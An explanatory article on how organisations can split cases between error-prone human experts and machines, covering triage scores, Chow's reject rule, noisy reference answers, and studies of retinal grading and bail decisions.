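# Dividing decisions between human experts and machines when both make mistakes

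## What is divided between experts and machines, and why not all or nothing?

Many organisations employ experts to judge a stream of similar cases. Ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina, assessors accept or refuse insurance claims, and reviewers pick papers for a conference. These experts make mistakes, and two of them often disagree about the same case. A machine that can judge the same cases also makes mistakes, but some of them are on cases the experts get right. Once such a machine is available, the organisation has to decide which cases the experts should judge and which the machine should.

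*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automating a task also means choosing which instances of it to automate. The usual approach is to compare the error rates of the experts and the machine, then give all the work to whichever makes fewer errors. This comparison is incomplete because a machine with the lower average error rate may still be the wrong choice for many instances.

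### The units of work

An organisation can divide work between experts and machines by case, by category or by factor. A case is one item to be decided, such as a scan, a claim or a submitted paper. Dividing by case means sending one claim to the machine and the next to an assessor based on the details of each claim. A category is a set of cases that the person or rule assigning the work treats alike, such as all claims for broken windscreens, and it is assigned as a whole. Factors are the separate judgments that together produce one decision. On a claim for a flooded kitchen, the machine might price the repairs while an assessor judges whether the policy covers the flood and whether the claimant is honest.

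Dividing decisions into smaller units makes it possible to match each unit more closely to the party better at it, but requires more knowledge. To assign single cases well, someone must estimate how likely the expert and the machine each are to be wrong on each case. Assigning whole categories requires only one error rate per party per category, and staff can state the resulting rule in a sentence. Dividing the factors within a decision requires a method for combining the separate judgments.

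Scoring people and machines requires a reference answer, which the organisation treats as correct but which may be wrong. Disagreement is the variation among experts' answers to the same case, and it is different from error. If two assessors accept a claim and a third refuses it, somebody is wrong, but we cannot tell who from the vote alone. Three assessors who agree may all have missed the same forged receipt. Loss measures how bad a wrong or inexact decision is. It might be one per mistake for a yes-or-no claim, or perhaps the squared distance from the right figure for a repair estimate. The team loss is the average loss when each case goes to the expert or machine assigned to it.

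In a handover, the machine decides a case or a category of cases, and no person reviews the result. In a deferral, the machine passes a case to a person, who decides it. With advice, the machine suggests an answer, but a person decides the case and may overrule the machine. The error rate after a handover is the machine's own, while the error rate with advice is that of a person who has seen the machine's answer, which can't be calculated from the separate records of the person and the machine.

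People also prefer some of these arrangements to others. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) described four degrees of delegation: a person alone, a person leading with a machine's help, a machine leading with a person's help, and full automation. They asked American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, about 100 tasks and kept 992 responses. Respondents most often wanted a person to lead and seldom chose full automation, which was not the average choice for any task. One version of the survey asked about doing the task oneself, and the other about asking someone else to do it. Each task got only about five answers per version, with little agreement among them, so the survey is weak evidence about any single task. It also measured what people wanted in 2019, not whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

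### A worked example: 1,000 claims

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in four equal categories, A to D. All the numbers here are invented. Every mistake counts the same.

| Category | Claims | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the machine | Better party | Mistakes under the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 10 (4%) | 20 (8%) | people | 10 |
| B | 250 | 25 (10%) | 15 (6%) | machine | 15 |
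| C | 250 | 50 (20%) | 25 (10%) | machine | 25 |
| D | 250 | 30 (12%) | 50 (20%) | people | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 (11.5%) | 110 (11%) | | 80 (8%) |

On average, the machine's error rate is half a percentage point lower than people's. If the insurer therefore gives the machine all 1,000 claims, it makes five fewer mistakes than if people decided them all. If people keep A and D and the machine takes B and C, the insurer makes 35 fewer.

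The averages hide this because large differences cancel out. Handing over B and C removes 35 mistakes, but handing over A and D as well adds 30 back. The remaining half-point gap makes the expert and the machine look nearly equal, although they are far apart in every category.

The same holds for any set of categories. Write $w_k$ for category $k$'s share of the cases, $h_k$ for the people's error rate there and $m_k$ for the machine's. Giving each category to the better party yields a team loss of

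$$\sum_k w_k \min(h_k, m_k) \;\le\; \min\Big(\sum_k w_k h_k,\; \sum_k w_k m_k\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the result of the better party working alone. The inequality holds because each term on the left is no larger than either $w_k h_k$ or $w_k m_k$. The two sides are equal only if one party does at least as well as the other in every category. Otherwise a split beats either party working alone, which is called complementarity.

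Average error rates also depend on the mix of work. Suppose category C shrinks to 100 claims and D grows to 400, while the error rates within each category stay the same. People now make 103 mistakes and the machine makes 125, so people do better overall. But the best assignment still has people handling A and D.

Four categories can be assigned in sixteen ways, and some are worse than not splitting at all. An insurer that got every category backwards, with the machine on A and D and people on B and C, would make 145 mistakes. A category's average can also hide differences between claims, just as the overall average hides differences between categories. In category A, people make 10 mistakes and the machine makes 20. If these are on 30 different claims, a perfect sorter of individual claims could avoid them all. But if the machine gets the same 10 claims wrong as people do, plus 10 more,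 no sorting within A can do better than leaving the whole category to people.

Gains of this kind also appear in real data. Raghu and colleagues studied retinal photographs that several doctors had graded independently for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They treated the grade doctors agreed on after discussing each image as the correct one. Individual doctors erred on roughly 5.5 per cent of the images and the algorithm on 4 per cent. The best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5 per cent. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 per cent of the images, but doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong on about 5 per cent.

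Part of that gain came from redistributing the doctors' effort, which the claims example leaves out. When the algorithm took some of the images, the researchers assigned more doctors' grades to each remaining image. They recombined grades that doctors had already given, and no clinic ran the divided system, so the result shows a potential gain but not how doctors would have worked under that system.

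### Where the example departs from practice

The insurer in the example knows its error rates, but a real insurer has to estimate them from a sample, and samples within a category are small. Among 50 checked claims in category A, the difference between an error rate of 4 per cent and one of 8 per cent is only two claims. The reference answers used to count errors may also be wrong. The insurer cannot simply use the machine's own confidence scores instead. Raghu and colleagues found that their neural network's raw output was too poorly calibrated to serve as a probability of error, because its confidence did not match how often it was right, and they had to construct a separate estimate.

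The example also assumes that the machine stays the same. Suppliers update their models, and each update can shift the error rates used to decide the split. A developer may also design a machine for the split, training it only to handle B and C, its retained categories, and leaving A and D to people. Such a machine might do better on B and C because it doesn't also have to be accurate on A and D.

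Expert time is unlimited in the example. In practice, capacity, the number of cases or hours the available experts can handle, may be too small for the 500 claims in A and D.

The assumption most likely to be overlooked is that people will perform the same after the split as before it. The assessors' error rates of 4 and 12 per cent were measured while they handled all four categories, and those rates could change once they no longer handle B and C. Skill can fade with disuse. If the assessors can still see the machine's answers on the claims they keep, they may rely on them, which could make their decisions better or worse.

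### Fitts's list

Engineers had to consider how to divide work between people and machines long before machine learning. In March 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University completed a study for the American board developing air navigation equipment. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possible futures for the controller. Control might become fully automatic, or automatic with a person monitoring it. People might perform certain critical functions within a semi-automatic system, or remain in charge with help from better displays and computers.

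To choose among these, the group compared what people and machines do well. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once. These eleven statements became known as Fitts's list and started the study of function allocation, the branch of human-factors engineering concerned with dividing tasks between people and equipment.

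Fitts and colleagues were more careful than their list's later reputation suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and they were right. They listed pattern perception as a human strength, but the 2019 algorithm graded retinal photographs with fewer errors than the doctors. They noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control. They also thought people were poor monitors who get bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and proposed that machines should generally monitor people.

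Sixty years later the list was still widely used and still under attack. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews the dispute. Critics complained that the list fixes the allocation permanently and has no place for tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly. Some rejected the comparison altogether because automation changes what people are good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a theory that explains how engineers have allocated work, rather than as a method for design. On their account, engineers automate the tasks that machines do better than people.

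Even on that defence, the comparison is between functions in general. If the function is "assessing claims", the comparison is again 11.5 against 11 per cent, and the machine gets every claim. Dividing the function into smaller ones, such as reading a photograph or adding up costs, comes close to assigning factors. But the list can't be used to judge whether an assessor or a machine is more likely to be wrong about a particular claim.

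### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, worked at the level of the single case. He studied machines that read printed characters, some of them too smudged to identify. In his 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the recogniser has one channel for each character and another for rejections, and the designer may seek the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. In 1970 Chow published the general relation between errors and rejections, and the rule at its centre is now named after him.

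The derivation takes a few lines. Let a mistake cost 1 and a rejection cost $c$. For a case $x$, the machine has a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each possible answer $y$. If it gives the likeliest answer, it is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, which is also its expected loss. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the case. So the machine should reject when

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) \ge c.$$

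*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of this with two possible answers and $c = 0.2$. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form that also covers other losses, in which the machine rejects a case when its expected loss on that case reaches $c$.

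Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually are not. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections.

Chow's rule has a more serious problem when work is divided with experts, and perfect probabilities would not fix it. The rule uses a single constant, $c$, to represent everything that happens after a rejection, but an assessor who receives a rejected case may get it wrong, and is more likely to do so on some cases than on others. In an invented example with two claims, where only mistakes count, the machine has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong on the first claim and 15 per cent on the second. The assessor's chances are 40 and 5 per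 cent. With $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule sends only the first claim to the assessor, because the machine's chance of error exceeds $c$ there, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.55. The opposite assignment gives 0.30, because the assessor is more likely than the machine to be wrong on the first claim and less likely on the second.

The rule leaves out the expert's expected loss on the same case. Subtracting the machine's expected loss from the expert's gives the triage score, and a high score favours the machine. Raghu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their retinal photographs. Sorting the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, much as Chow proposed, beat both full automation and doctors working alone. Sorting them by separate estimates of the doctors' and the algorithm's chances of error did better, and sorting by the true difference in those chances did better still. However,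 their estimate of the doctors' chance of error was only a stand-in, taken from a network trained to predict whether doctors would disagree about an image.

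## How can errors be measured when the experts disagree?

Raghu and colleagues estimated doctors' errors with a model trained on whether the doctors agreed. Its training data therefore didn't distinguish an image on which every doctor missed the same sign of disease from one they all read correctly. An organisation has to know why its experts disagree before using disagreement as a substitute for error.

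### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement is random variation. An assessor who refuses a claim on Monday might have accepted it on Thursday, and an insurer can measure how often this happens by giving assessors old claims again without telling them. Other disagreement comes from stable differences between experts. One assessor may be stricter than a colleague on every sort of claim. The insurer can detect this by having both judge the same claims, or by assigning claims at random and checking whether one still refuses far more. Some questions also have no single right answer. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about a bold paper with thin evidence and still differ on whether a conference should accept it.

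Ordinary records rarely separate these, because most cases are decided once, by one expert. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, groups the unobserved influences on a judge into a single term for unpredictability. It also proposes a second sign that the facts of a case carry little weight: an outsider can predict the decision before the judge has heard the case. But the unpredictable part of a decision may also reflect relevant facts that the judge knew and the database lacks, so it can't all be counted as random variation.

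A small model shows what disagreement can and can't reveal about error. Suppose expert $j$ estimates the repair cost on claim $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = t_i + s_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $t_i$ is the right figure, $s_i$ is a mistake all the experts share on that claim, $b_j$ is the expert's standing tendency to go high or low, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. Subtract one expert's estimate from another's and both $t_i$ and $s_i$ disappear. If the remaining terms average zero and are independent of everything else, half the mean squared difference between two experts is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the variances of the last two terms. The mean squared error is $E[s_i^2] + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Disagreement therefore gives a minimum for the error, and shared mistakes add an unknown amount on top.

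When two experts give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Suppose two assessors are each wrong on 10 per cent of claims. They would disagree on 18 per cent of claims if their mistakes were independent, but on none if they were wrong about the same claims.

### When there is no right answer

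When a question has no right answer, disagreement between experts doesn't even establish a minimum number of errors, because neither answer has to be a mistake. An organisation then can't assign cases to whichever expert or machine makes fewer errors until it has decided what it wants from an answer.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) separates two purposes for collecting human judgments. Some users need one answer per case and care about what the judges have in common, while others want to know how the judges differ. For the first purpose, an organisation can adopt a standard, such as the answer most of its experts would give, and define loss as departure from it. A machine may then do better than an individual expert, but only at predicting the panel's answer. For the second purpose, a machine that always gives the most common answer would remove the variety the organisation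 wanted. The remaining grounds for assigning work include cost, speed, consistency, and who has to answer for the decision.

Many decisions contain both sorts of question. A judge setting bail has to forecast whether the defendant will return to court, and the forecast will prove right or wrong. The judge must also decide how much risk justifies jailing someone, and two judges with identical forecasts can reasonably differ on that. An organisation can compare people and machines on the forecast, but the comparison does not settle the second question.

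### Adjudicated reference answers

When a right answer exists but nobody can look it up, several experts can discuss the case and settle on a reference answer, a process called adjudication. Unlike a vote, discussion allows a doctor who has spotted a small haemorrhage to point it out to the others. But it can also allow a confident colleague to talk the others out of a correct answer.

Raghu and colleagues used adjudicated grades to calculate an error rate for each image. Doctors graded the images on a five-point scale, and a grade of 3 or more meant that the patient needed a specialist. Write $y_{ij} = 1$ if doctor $j$ would refer the patient in image $i$ and 0 if not, and $a_i$ for the adjudicated answer in the same form. With $n_i$ doctors grading the image separately, the human error rate on that case is

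$$h_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} |y_{ij} - a_i|.$$

For image $i$, $h_i$ is the share of individual doctors whose answer differs from the adjudicated one. If two doctors out of five differ, $h_i$ is 0.4. Averaging $h_i$ over all the images gives an overall error rate for the doctors, measured against the panel.

The rate describes a doctor picked at random from those who graded the image, so it mixes random variation with stable differences between doctors. It is also imprecise when few doctors have graded a case. If each doctor has a 20 per cent chance of error on some image, three independent doctors will all get it right about half the time, and the image will look like one that doctors never get wrong. Collecting enough grades is expensive. Most of the algorithm's training images had only one to three grades each, and the researchers kept the many separate grades and the adjudication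 for a much smaller test set.

### When the reference is wrong

Adjudicating panels make mistakes too. Let $e$ be the true error rate of the expert or machine being scored, and let $r$ be the error rate of the reference. On a yes-or-no question, the two answers differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the measured error rate is

$$e(1-r) + r(1-e) = e + r - 2er.$$

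Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine's true error rate is 5 per cent, the experts' is 12 per cent, and the reference is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of both. The machine's measured error rate is then 14 per cent and the experts' is 19.6 per cent. Even a flawless machine would have a measured error rate of 10 per cent. The machine still ranks ahead of the experts, but the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, a fall of one fifth. In general, independent mistakes in the reference multiply the gap by $1-2r$, where $r$ is the reference's error rate, so they can't reverse a ranking unless the reference is wrong more than half the time. An organisation that knows $r$ can also recover the true rate from a measured rate $m$, as $(m-r)/(1-2r)$.

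Everything changes if the mistakes are not independent. Let $q$ be the share of cases on which the reference and the party being scored are both wrong. On those cases their answers match, and the mistake goes uncounted. The measured error rate becomes

$$e + r - 2q.$$

The experts may well make the same mistakes as the panel, because they learned from the same textbooks and have seen the same sorts of cases. The table shows the formula applied to 1,000 invented cases, with the reference wrong on 100 of them.

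| Party | Truly wrong | Wrong together with the reference | Differs from the reference | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, independent mistakes | 50 | 5 | 140 | 14% |
| Experts, independent mistakes | 120 | 12 | 196 | 19.6% |
| Experts, mistakes mostly shared with the panel | 120 | 90 | 40 | 4% |

In the last row, the experts appear to be wrong less than a third as often as the machine, when they are actually wrong more than twice as often. Even in less extreme cases, the experts wrongly appear more accurate than the machine once they are wrong on more than 40 of the 100 cases that the panel got wrong.

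A machine can benefit in the same way. Developers often train it on experts' answers, so it can learn the experts' shared mistakes and then score well against a panel that makes them too. In the retinal study, the network learned from doctors' grades and doctors also supplied the adjudicated answers, so a mistake common to the profession could have raised the score of either the network or the doctors. A larger panel from that profession would not expose such a mistake. The organisation needs other evidence, such as a biopsy or a later outcome, including for some cases on which everybody agreed.

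### What a majority vote can correct

Instead of adjudicating, an organisation can take a vote. If three experts each err with probability $p$, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If three experts err independently, each with probability $p = 0.10$, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 0.027 and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.001, so their majority vote is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. The vote removes most of the error because experts who err independently are seldom wrong on the same case. Five such experts would bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

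Shared mistakes reduce or remove this gain. If all three experts are wrong on the same 10 per cent of cases, so is the majority. If they are all wrong together on only 6 per cent of cases, and each makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to reach an overall error rate of 10 per cent, the majority is wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time. Adding more experts who are wrong on the same 6 per cent would not bring the rate below 6 per cent. The majority can even be wrong more often than each expert. Three experts who each make 10 mistakes in 100 cases make 30 in total, and if exactly two experts are wrong on each misjudged case, the majority is wrong on 15 cases.

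Scoring experts and a machine against the experts' majority vote also favours the experts. Suppose three independent experts and a machine all have a true error rate of 10 per cent. Each expert differs from the majority only when both colleagues take the other side, which happens on 9 per cent of cases. The machine, which has no vote, differs from the majority on 12.2 per cent, so it looks worse than the experts although it is equally good. A fair comparison scores both an expert and the machine against only the remaining experts' answers. Even then, as Omar and colleagues point out, individual people also depart from the majority, so nobody can tell whether a machine's score is poor without knowing what a person would get. Statistical tests for replacing an annotator include that comparison.

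### When the decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a decision can be checked against what happened later, so experts don't have to agree on the right answer. For example, a defendant released before trial either returns to court or doesn't. But the experts' own decisions determine which outcomes are missing. A defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody learns whether jailing him was a mistake, and a lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

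Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 defendants have identical records. A strict judge releases 60 of them, and 6 fail to appear in court. A researcher who assumes that the 40 in jail would also have failed at a rate of 10 per cent will estimate that releasing everybody leads to 10 failures. But the judge met these people, and may have jailed the ones who seemed most likely to run. If 16 of the 40 would have failed, releasing everybody leads to 22 failures. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges deciding bail probably rely on facts that the data omit, and that estimates that ignore those facts may be badly biased.

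Researchers can treat the true outcome as hidden and estimate it with a statistical model. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) does this for Prince William County, Virginia, where judges usually consider a risk tool's recommendation before they decide. The model treats both the recommendation and the judge's decision as error-prone signs of what the defendant would have done. Using the same approach, *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that 17.9 per cent of defendants would reoffend or miss a court date. It also estimates that when the tool recommended release, judges correctly released defendants only 54.7 per cent of the time. Nobody observed the true outcomes, so the accuracy of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions.

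Differences in strictness between experts provide stronger evidence. In the invented example, suppose a lenient judge is randomly assigned 100 comparable defendants and releases 90, of whom 15 fail to appear. If all 100 were released, between 15 and 25 would fail to appear, depending on how many of the 10 jailed defendants did so. The same range must hold, apart from chance variation, for the strict judge's 100. Since 6 of the people she released failed to appear, between 9 and 19 of the 40 she jailed, or 22.5 to 47.5 per cent, would have done so. This estimate requires no assumption about what she noticed in the courtroom.

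### Judges and algorithms in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences of this kind to study bail in New York City. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict from the record whether a released defendant would fail to appear, the only risk New York law allowed bail judges to consider. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

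The judges could still have made those releases knowing the risk was high. To test this, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency, which they could compare because the court rota assigned cases to judges more or less by chance. If judges rank defendants by risk, a stricter judge should begin by jailing the riskiest people a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient group could have drawn all the extra people it jailed from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of them came from there.

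Compared with the most lenient group, the stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and cut failures to appear by 18.7 per cent. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut while raising the jailing rate by 6.3 points. This is the study's most reliable comparison because it only adds jailings among defendants whom lenient judges had released, and the outcomes for those defendants are known.

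The better-known figures come from a simulation that ranks all defendants afresh. Following the algorithm's ranking would cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent at the judges' own release rate, or jail 41.8 per cent fewer people with the same level of failures. Some of the defendants it would release had been jailed by judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that, for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they simulated several possibilities about the role of unrecorded facts, and the results stayed broadly similar. The journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), adds that the gains extend to violent crime and can come with smaller racial disparities. The researchers expected judges to use the algorithm as an aid and to follow it only some of the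 time.

To find out why the judges did worse, they also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the record, then released defendants starting with those it thought judges were most likely to release. This "predicted judge" beat the real ones by a wide margin. On the whole, then, judges' departures from their usual pattern did harm, as random variation would, even though judges have all the information in the record and more, which ought to make those departures helpful.

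Random variation is only part of the explanation. *The use of algorithms in society* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a mistake it calls "Current Offense Bias": judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the present charge is minor. To the extent that judges share this bias, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. It was revealed by outcomes from outside the courtroom.

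There is also evidence that some departures from a model are made for good reasons. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines judges' written justifications in cases from Harris County, Texas, that looked alike in the data but ended differently. Some differences came from errors on forms, and others from crimes in other counties that the database missed or from details that emerged at the hearing. One judge granted a personal bond partly because he or she knew that the defendant had been in custody elsewhere. This is compatible with the New York result, which concerns departures on average, but no single departure can be counted as an error just because a model would have decided otherwise.

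### Replacing judges on only some cases

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, applied a more demanding test to the New York judges by examining them one at a time and dropping three assumptions. He argued that Kleinberg and colleagues, by pooling the judges, had to assume that all of them weigh the harms of jail and release alike, that those harms are the same for every defendant, and that no judge has better private information than another.

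His test assumes that a judge jails everyone whose risk, as she sees it, exceeds some level. If her forecasts are accurate, any group she releases must fail at an average rate no higher than that level, and any group she jails must have an average risk no lower than it. This holds even if she knows things that the record omits. In the invented example above, at most 47.5 per cent of the defendants the strict judge jailed would have failed. If she also released a group with worse records and 55 per cent of them failed, she has ranked the two groups the wrong way round, and neither private information nor strictness could justify both decisions.

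In the 2022 draft, Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who together had heard 243,118 cases. He divided defendants into tenths by predicted risk and used the leniency of other judges to set bounds on the possible failure rates of those in jail. At least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. This is a minimum because the test detects only clear misrankings. The minimum rose to as much as 32 per cent under different assumptions about which characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake. The judges who failed the test reacted too little to risk, treating the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. For each of them, the largest misranking involved defendants in the top or bottom two tenths of predicted risk.

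He then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced these judges on some or all of their cases. He scored each arrangement by a weighted average of failures to appear and detentions, and tried many weights. The missing outcomes leave a range of possible scores, so he compared the worst possible ones. When the algorithm decided only the cases at the two extremes and the judges kept the rest, the result was at least as good as the judges' own at every weight, and up to 20 per cent better. Replacing the judges on all their cases gave better results at most weights but results up to 25 per cent worse at others. In the cases between the extremes, what the judges learned in court may have helped more than the algorithm's consistency. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make results worse.

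These findings depend on an assumption about what judges value. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain that the test allows a judge to be more lenient towards younger defendants, for example, only if the researcher has listed age among the characteristics that may matter to judges in themselves. The data don't include family circumstances, so if a judge is reluctant to jail married defendants, and they also happen to be more likely to miss court, the test could wrongly classify her sympathy as a bad forecast. Rambachan and Ludwig got similar results with several lists of characteristics, though no list could include characteristics the courts hadn't recorded. The cases also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail, so the same judges may not make the same mistakes under the new rules.

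## Which individual cases should the machine take?

In one arrangement Rambachan tested, judges still decided the case of every defendant whose predicted risk was neither very high nor very low. An organisation can also choose between a person and the machine case by case. Raghu and colleagues formulated this choice as an optimisation problem.

### Splitting the cases into two sets

Let $U$ be the set of all cases. The organisation picks a subset $S$ for the machine and leaves the rest, $T$, to people. Write $g(x)$ for the machine's loss on case $x$, and $f(x,k)$ for the loss when people spend $k$ units of effort on it. A unit might be one doctor's grade or ten minutes of an assessor's time. If $B$ is the total effort available, the problem is

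$$\min \; \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B,$$

where every case belongs to exactly one of $S$ and $T$, and $k_x$ is the effort spent on case $x$.

Under full automation, $S = U$, so the second sum disappears and nobody spends any of the budget. When people do all the work, $T = U$, and the organisation can still choose to spend more effort on some cases than on others. For example, a hospital might ask for second opinions only on difficult scans.

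The formulation assumes the machine is fixed, although a developer could retrain it for the cases it keeps. It also treats the experts as interchangeable, so $k$ counts grades regardless of who gives them.

### The triage score

A thousand cases can be split in $2^{1000}$ ways, far too many to try. Raghu and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the share of cases that goes to the machine, $\alpha$, and dividing human effort equally among the rest. If there are $N$ cases and the budget is $cN$ units, each case in $T$ receives $k = c/(1-\alpha)$ units. The total loss is then

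$$\sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x,k) = \sum_{x \in U} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} \big[f(x,k) - g(x)\big].$$

The first sum on the right is the machine's loss on all the cases, which is the same however they are split. Only the second sum depends on the choice, and it is smallest when $T$ contains the cases with the lowest values of $f(x,k) - g(x)$. This difference is the triage score. The organisation gives the machine the $\alpha N$ cases with the highest scores. It repeats this for other values of $\alpha$, recalculating the scores each time because $k$ changes, and keeps the split with the lowest total loss.

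With $\alpha$ fixed, only the order of the scores matters. It can be right to give the machine cases that people would handle better, because human effort is more useful on other cases.

Giving a machine the routine cases can reduce total mistakes even when it is no better than a doctor on any kind of case, because doctors can then give the hard cases more readings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors have time for 3,000 readings and there are 3,000 scans. On the 2,000 routine scans, the machine and a single doctor each err 2 per cent of the time. On the 1,000 hard scans, the machine errs 15 per cent of the time and a doctor 12 per cent. If doctors read every scan once, they make 160 mistakes, while the machine alone would make 190. When the machine takes the routine scans instead, it makes 40 mistakes, and three doctors can read each hard scan. If the doctors err independently,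 their majority is wrong on about 4 per cent of the hard scans, or about 40, so the total falls from 160 to about 80.

All of that gain comes from using the freed effort for extra readings. If the three doctors always made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 160.

Raghu and colleagues also considered giving machine errors extra weight, because they may be harder to notice and correct, or because the people affected may prefer a human decision. The first sum in the objective becomes $\lambda \sum_{x \in S} g(x)$, and the score becomes $f(x,k) - \lambda g(x)$. With $\lambda = 5$, a 2 per cent chance of a machine error counts as much as a 10 per cent chance of a human one. As $\lambda$ rises, more cases go back to people. But if the machine never errs on a case, $\lambda g(x)$ is zero for any $\lambda$, so even an organisation that strongly distrusts machines could give them such cases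 if it could identify them.

### When people get worse under load

The number of cases people receive can also change how well they judge each one. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, assumed that accuracy falls as the load rises. They proved that, for any fixed load of $w$ cases, it is best to send people the $w$ cases on which a person would reduce the expected loss most. This is the triage rule with the sign reversed. Their algorithm tries every feasible load and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

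They estimated the expected human cost from the machine's probability for each case and people's average error rates. In their experiment, people classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. A false alarm cost 8 and a missed hostile object cost 12. Someone who followed the instructions perfectly would raise false alarms on 4.6 per cent of harmless objects and miss 13 per cent of hostile ones. If the machine gives an object a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, its best answer has an expected cost of 4, against about 0.96 for that person, so the person should decide. At a 2 per cent chance, the machine's expected cost is 0.24 and the person's is 0.39, so the machine should decide.

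One group of participants supplied the error rates at loads of 6 to 15 objects in two minutes. Another group of 14 valid participants then worked through batches of 30 objects under two policies. One policy used the ranking, while the other always sent people seven objects picked at random. The ranking gave a statistically significant reduction in average cost. Unlike in the retinal study, people in this experiment did the work assigned to them. However, random selection is easy to beat, and the participants followed a decision tree rather than using professional judgment.

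### The retinopathy study

Raghu and colleagues tested this method in 2019 on their retinal photographs. They trained a neural network to reproduce the spread of doctors' grades on each image, then added up the probabilities it gave to the grades that require a specialist. The network referred the patients whose images had the highest totals. The researchers set the cut-off so that it referred as many patients as the doctors' majority votes did, so it could not gain accuracy by referring more patients.

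Each image had several doctors' grades but only one answer from the network, so the researchers varied the network's cut-off to estimate its chance of error. They drew one doctor's grade for every image, counted the referrals, and had the network refer the same number of images from the top of its ranking. They repeated this 2,000 times and recorded how often the network's answer on each image differed from the panel's. They used these estimates to identify the 5 per cent of images on which doctors were the safer choice.

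A clinic couldn't sort new patients this way, because the calculation requires the reference answer, so the researchers had to predict errors from the image alone. Besides the network that predicted doctors' disagreement, they trained one to predict whether the main network's grades would differ from the doctors'. They ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and tried automating different shares of them. At best, triage lowered the error rate to about 3.5 per cent, half a percentage point below the network alone and two points below the doctors.

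Ranking cases by the true difference in error rates did better than ranking them by the predicted difference, so Raghu and colleagues concluded that work on predicting errors might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. A better stand-in for doctors' errors than their disagreement could close some of the gap, but some of it probably can't be closed, because the true scores came from the same pool of grades that the researchers sampled to measure the doctors' performance. If a doctor misread an easy image through a lapse of attention, the true score counted that lapse against the doctors, although nothing in the image could have predicted it.

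### No errors observed

The researchers also looked for images the network could take without making any mistakes. When they ranked the images by its uncertainty alone, it made no errors on the first 35 per cent. With the two error predictors, the share rose to 44 per cent. Both results held in each of three training runs.

The results on a second set of images were less reassuring. This set had no panel answers, so the researchers used half of each image's grades as the reference. In one of the three runs, the error predictors placed two misjudged images in the first tenth of the ranking, which cut the error-free share from 24 per cent to 10 per cent.

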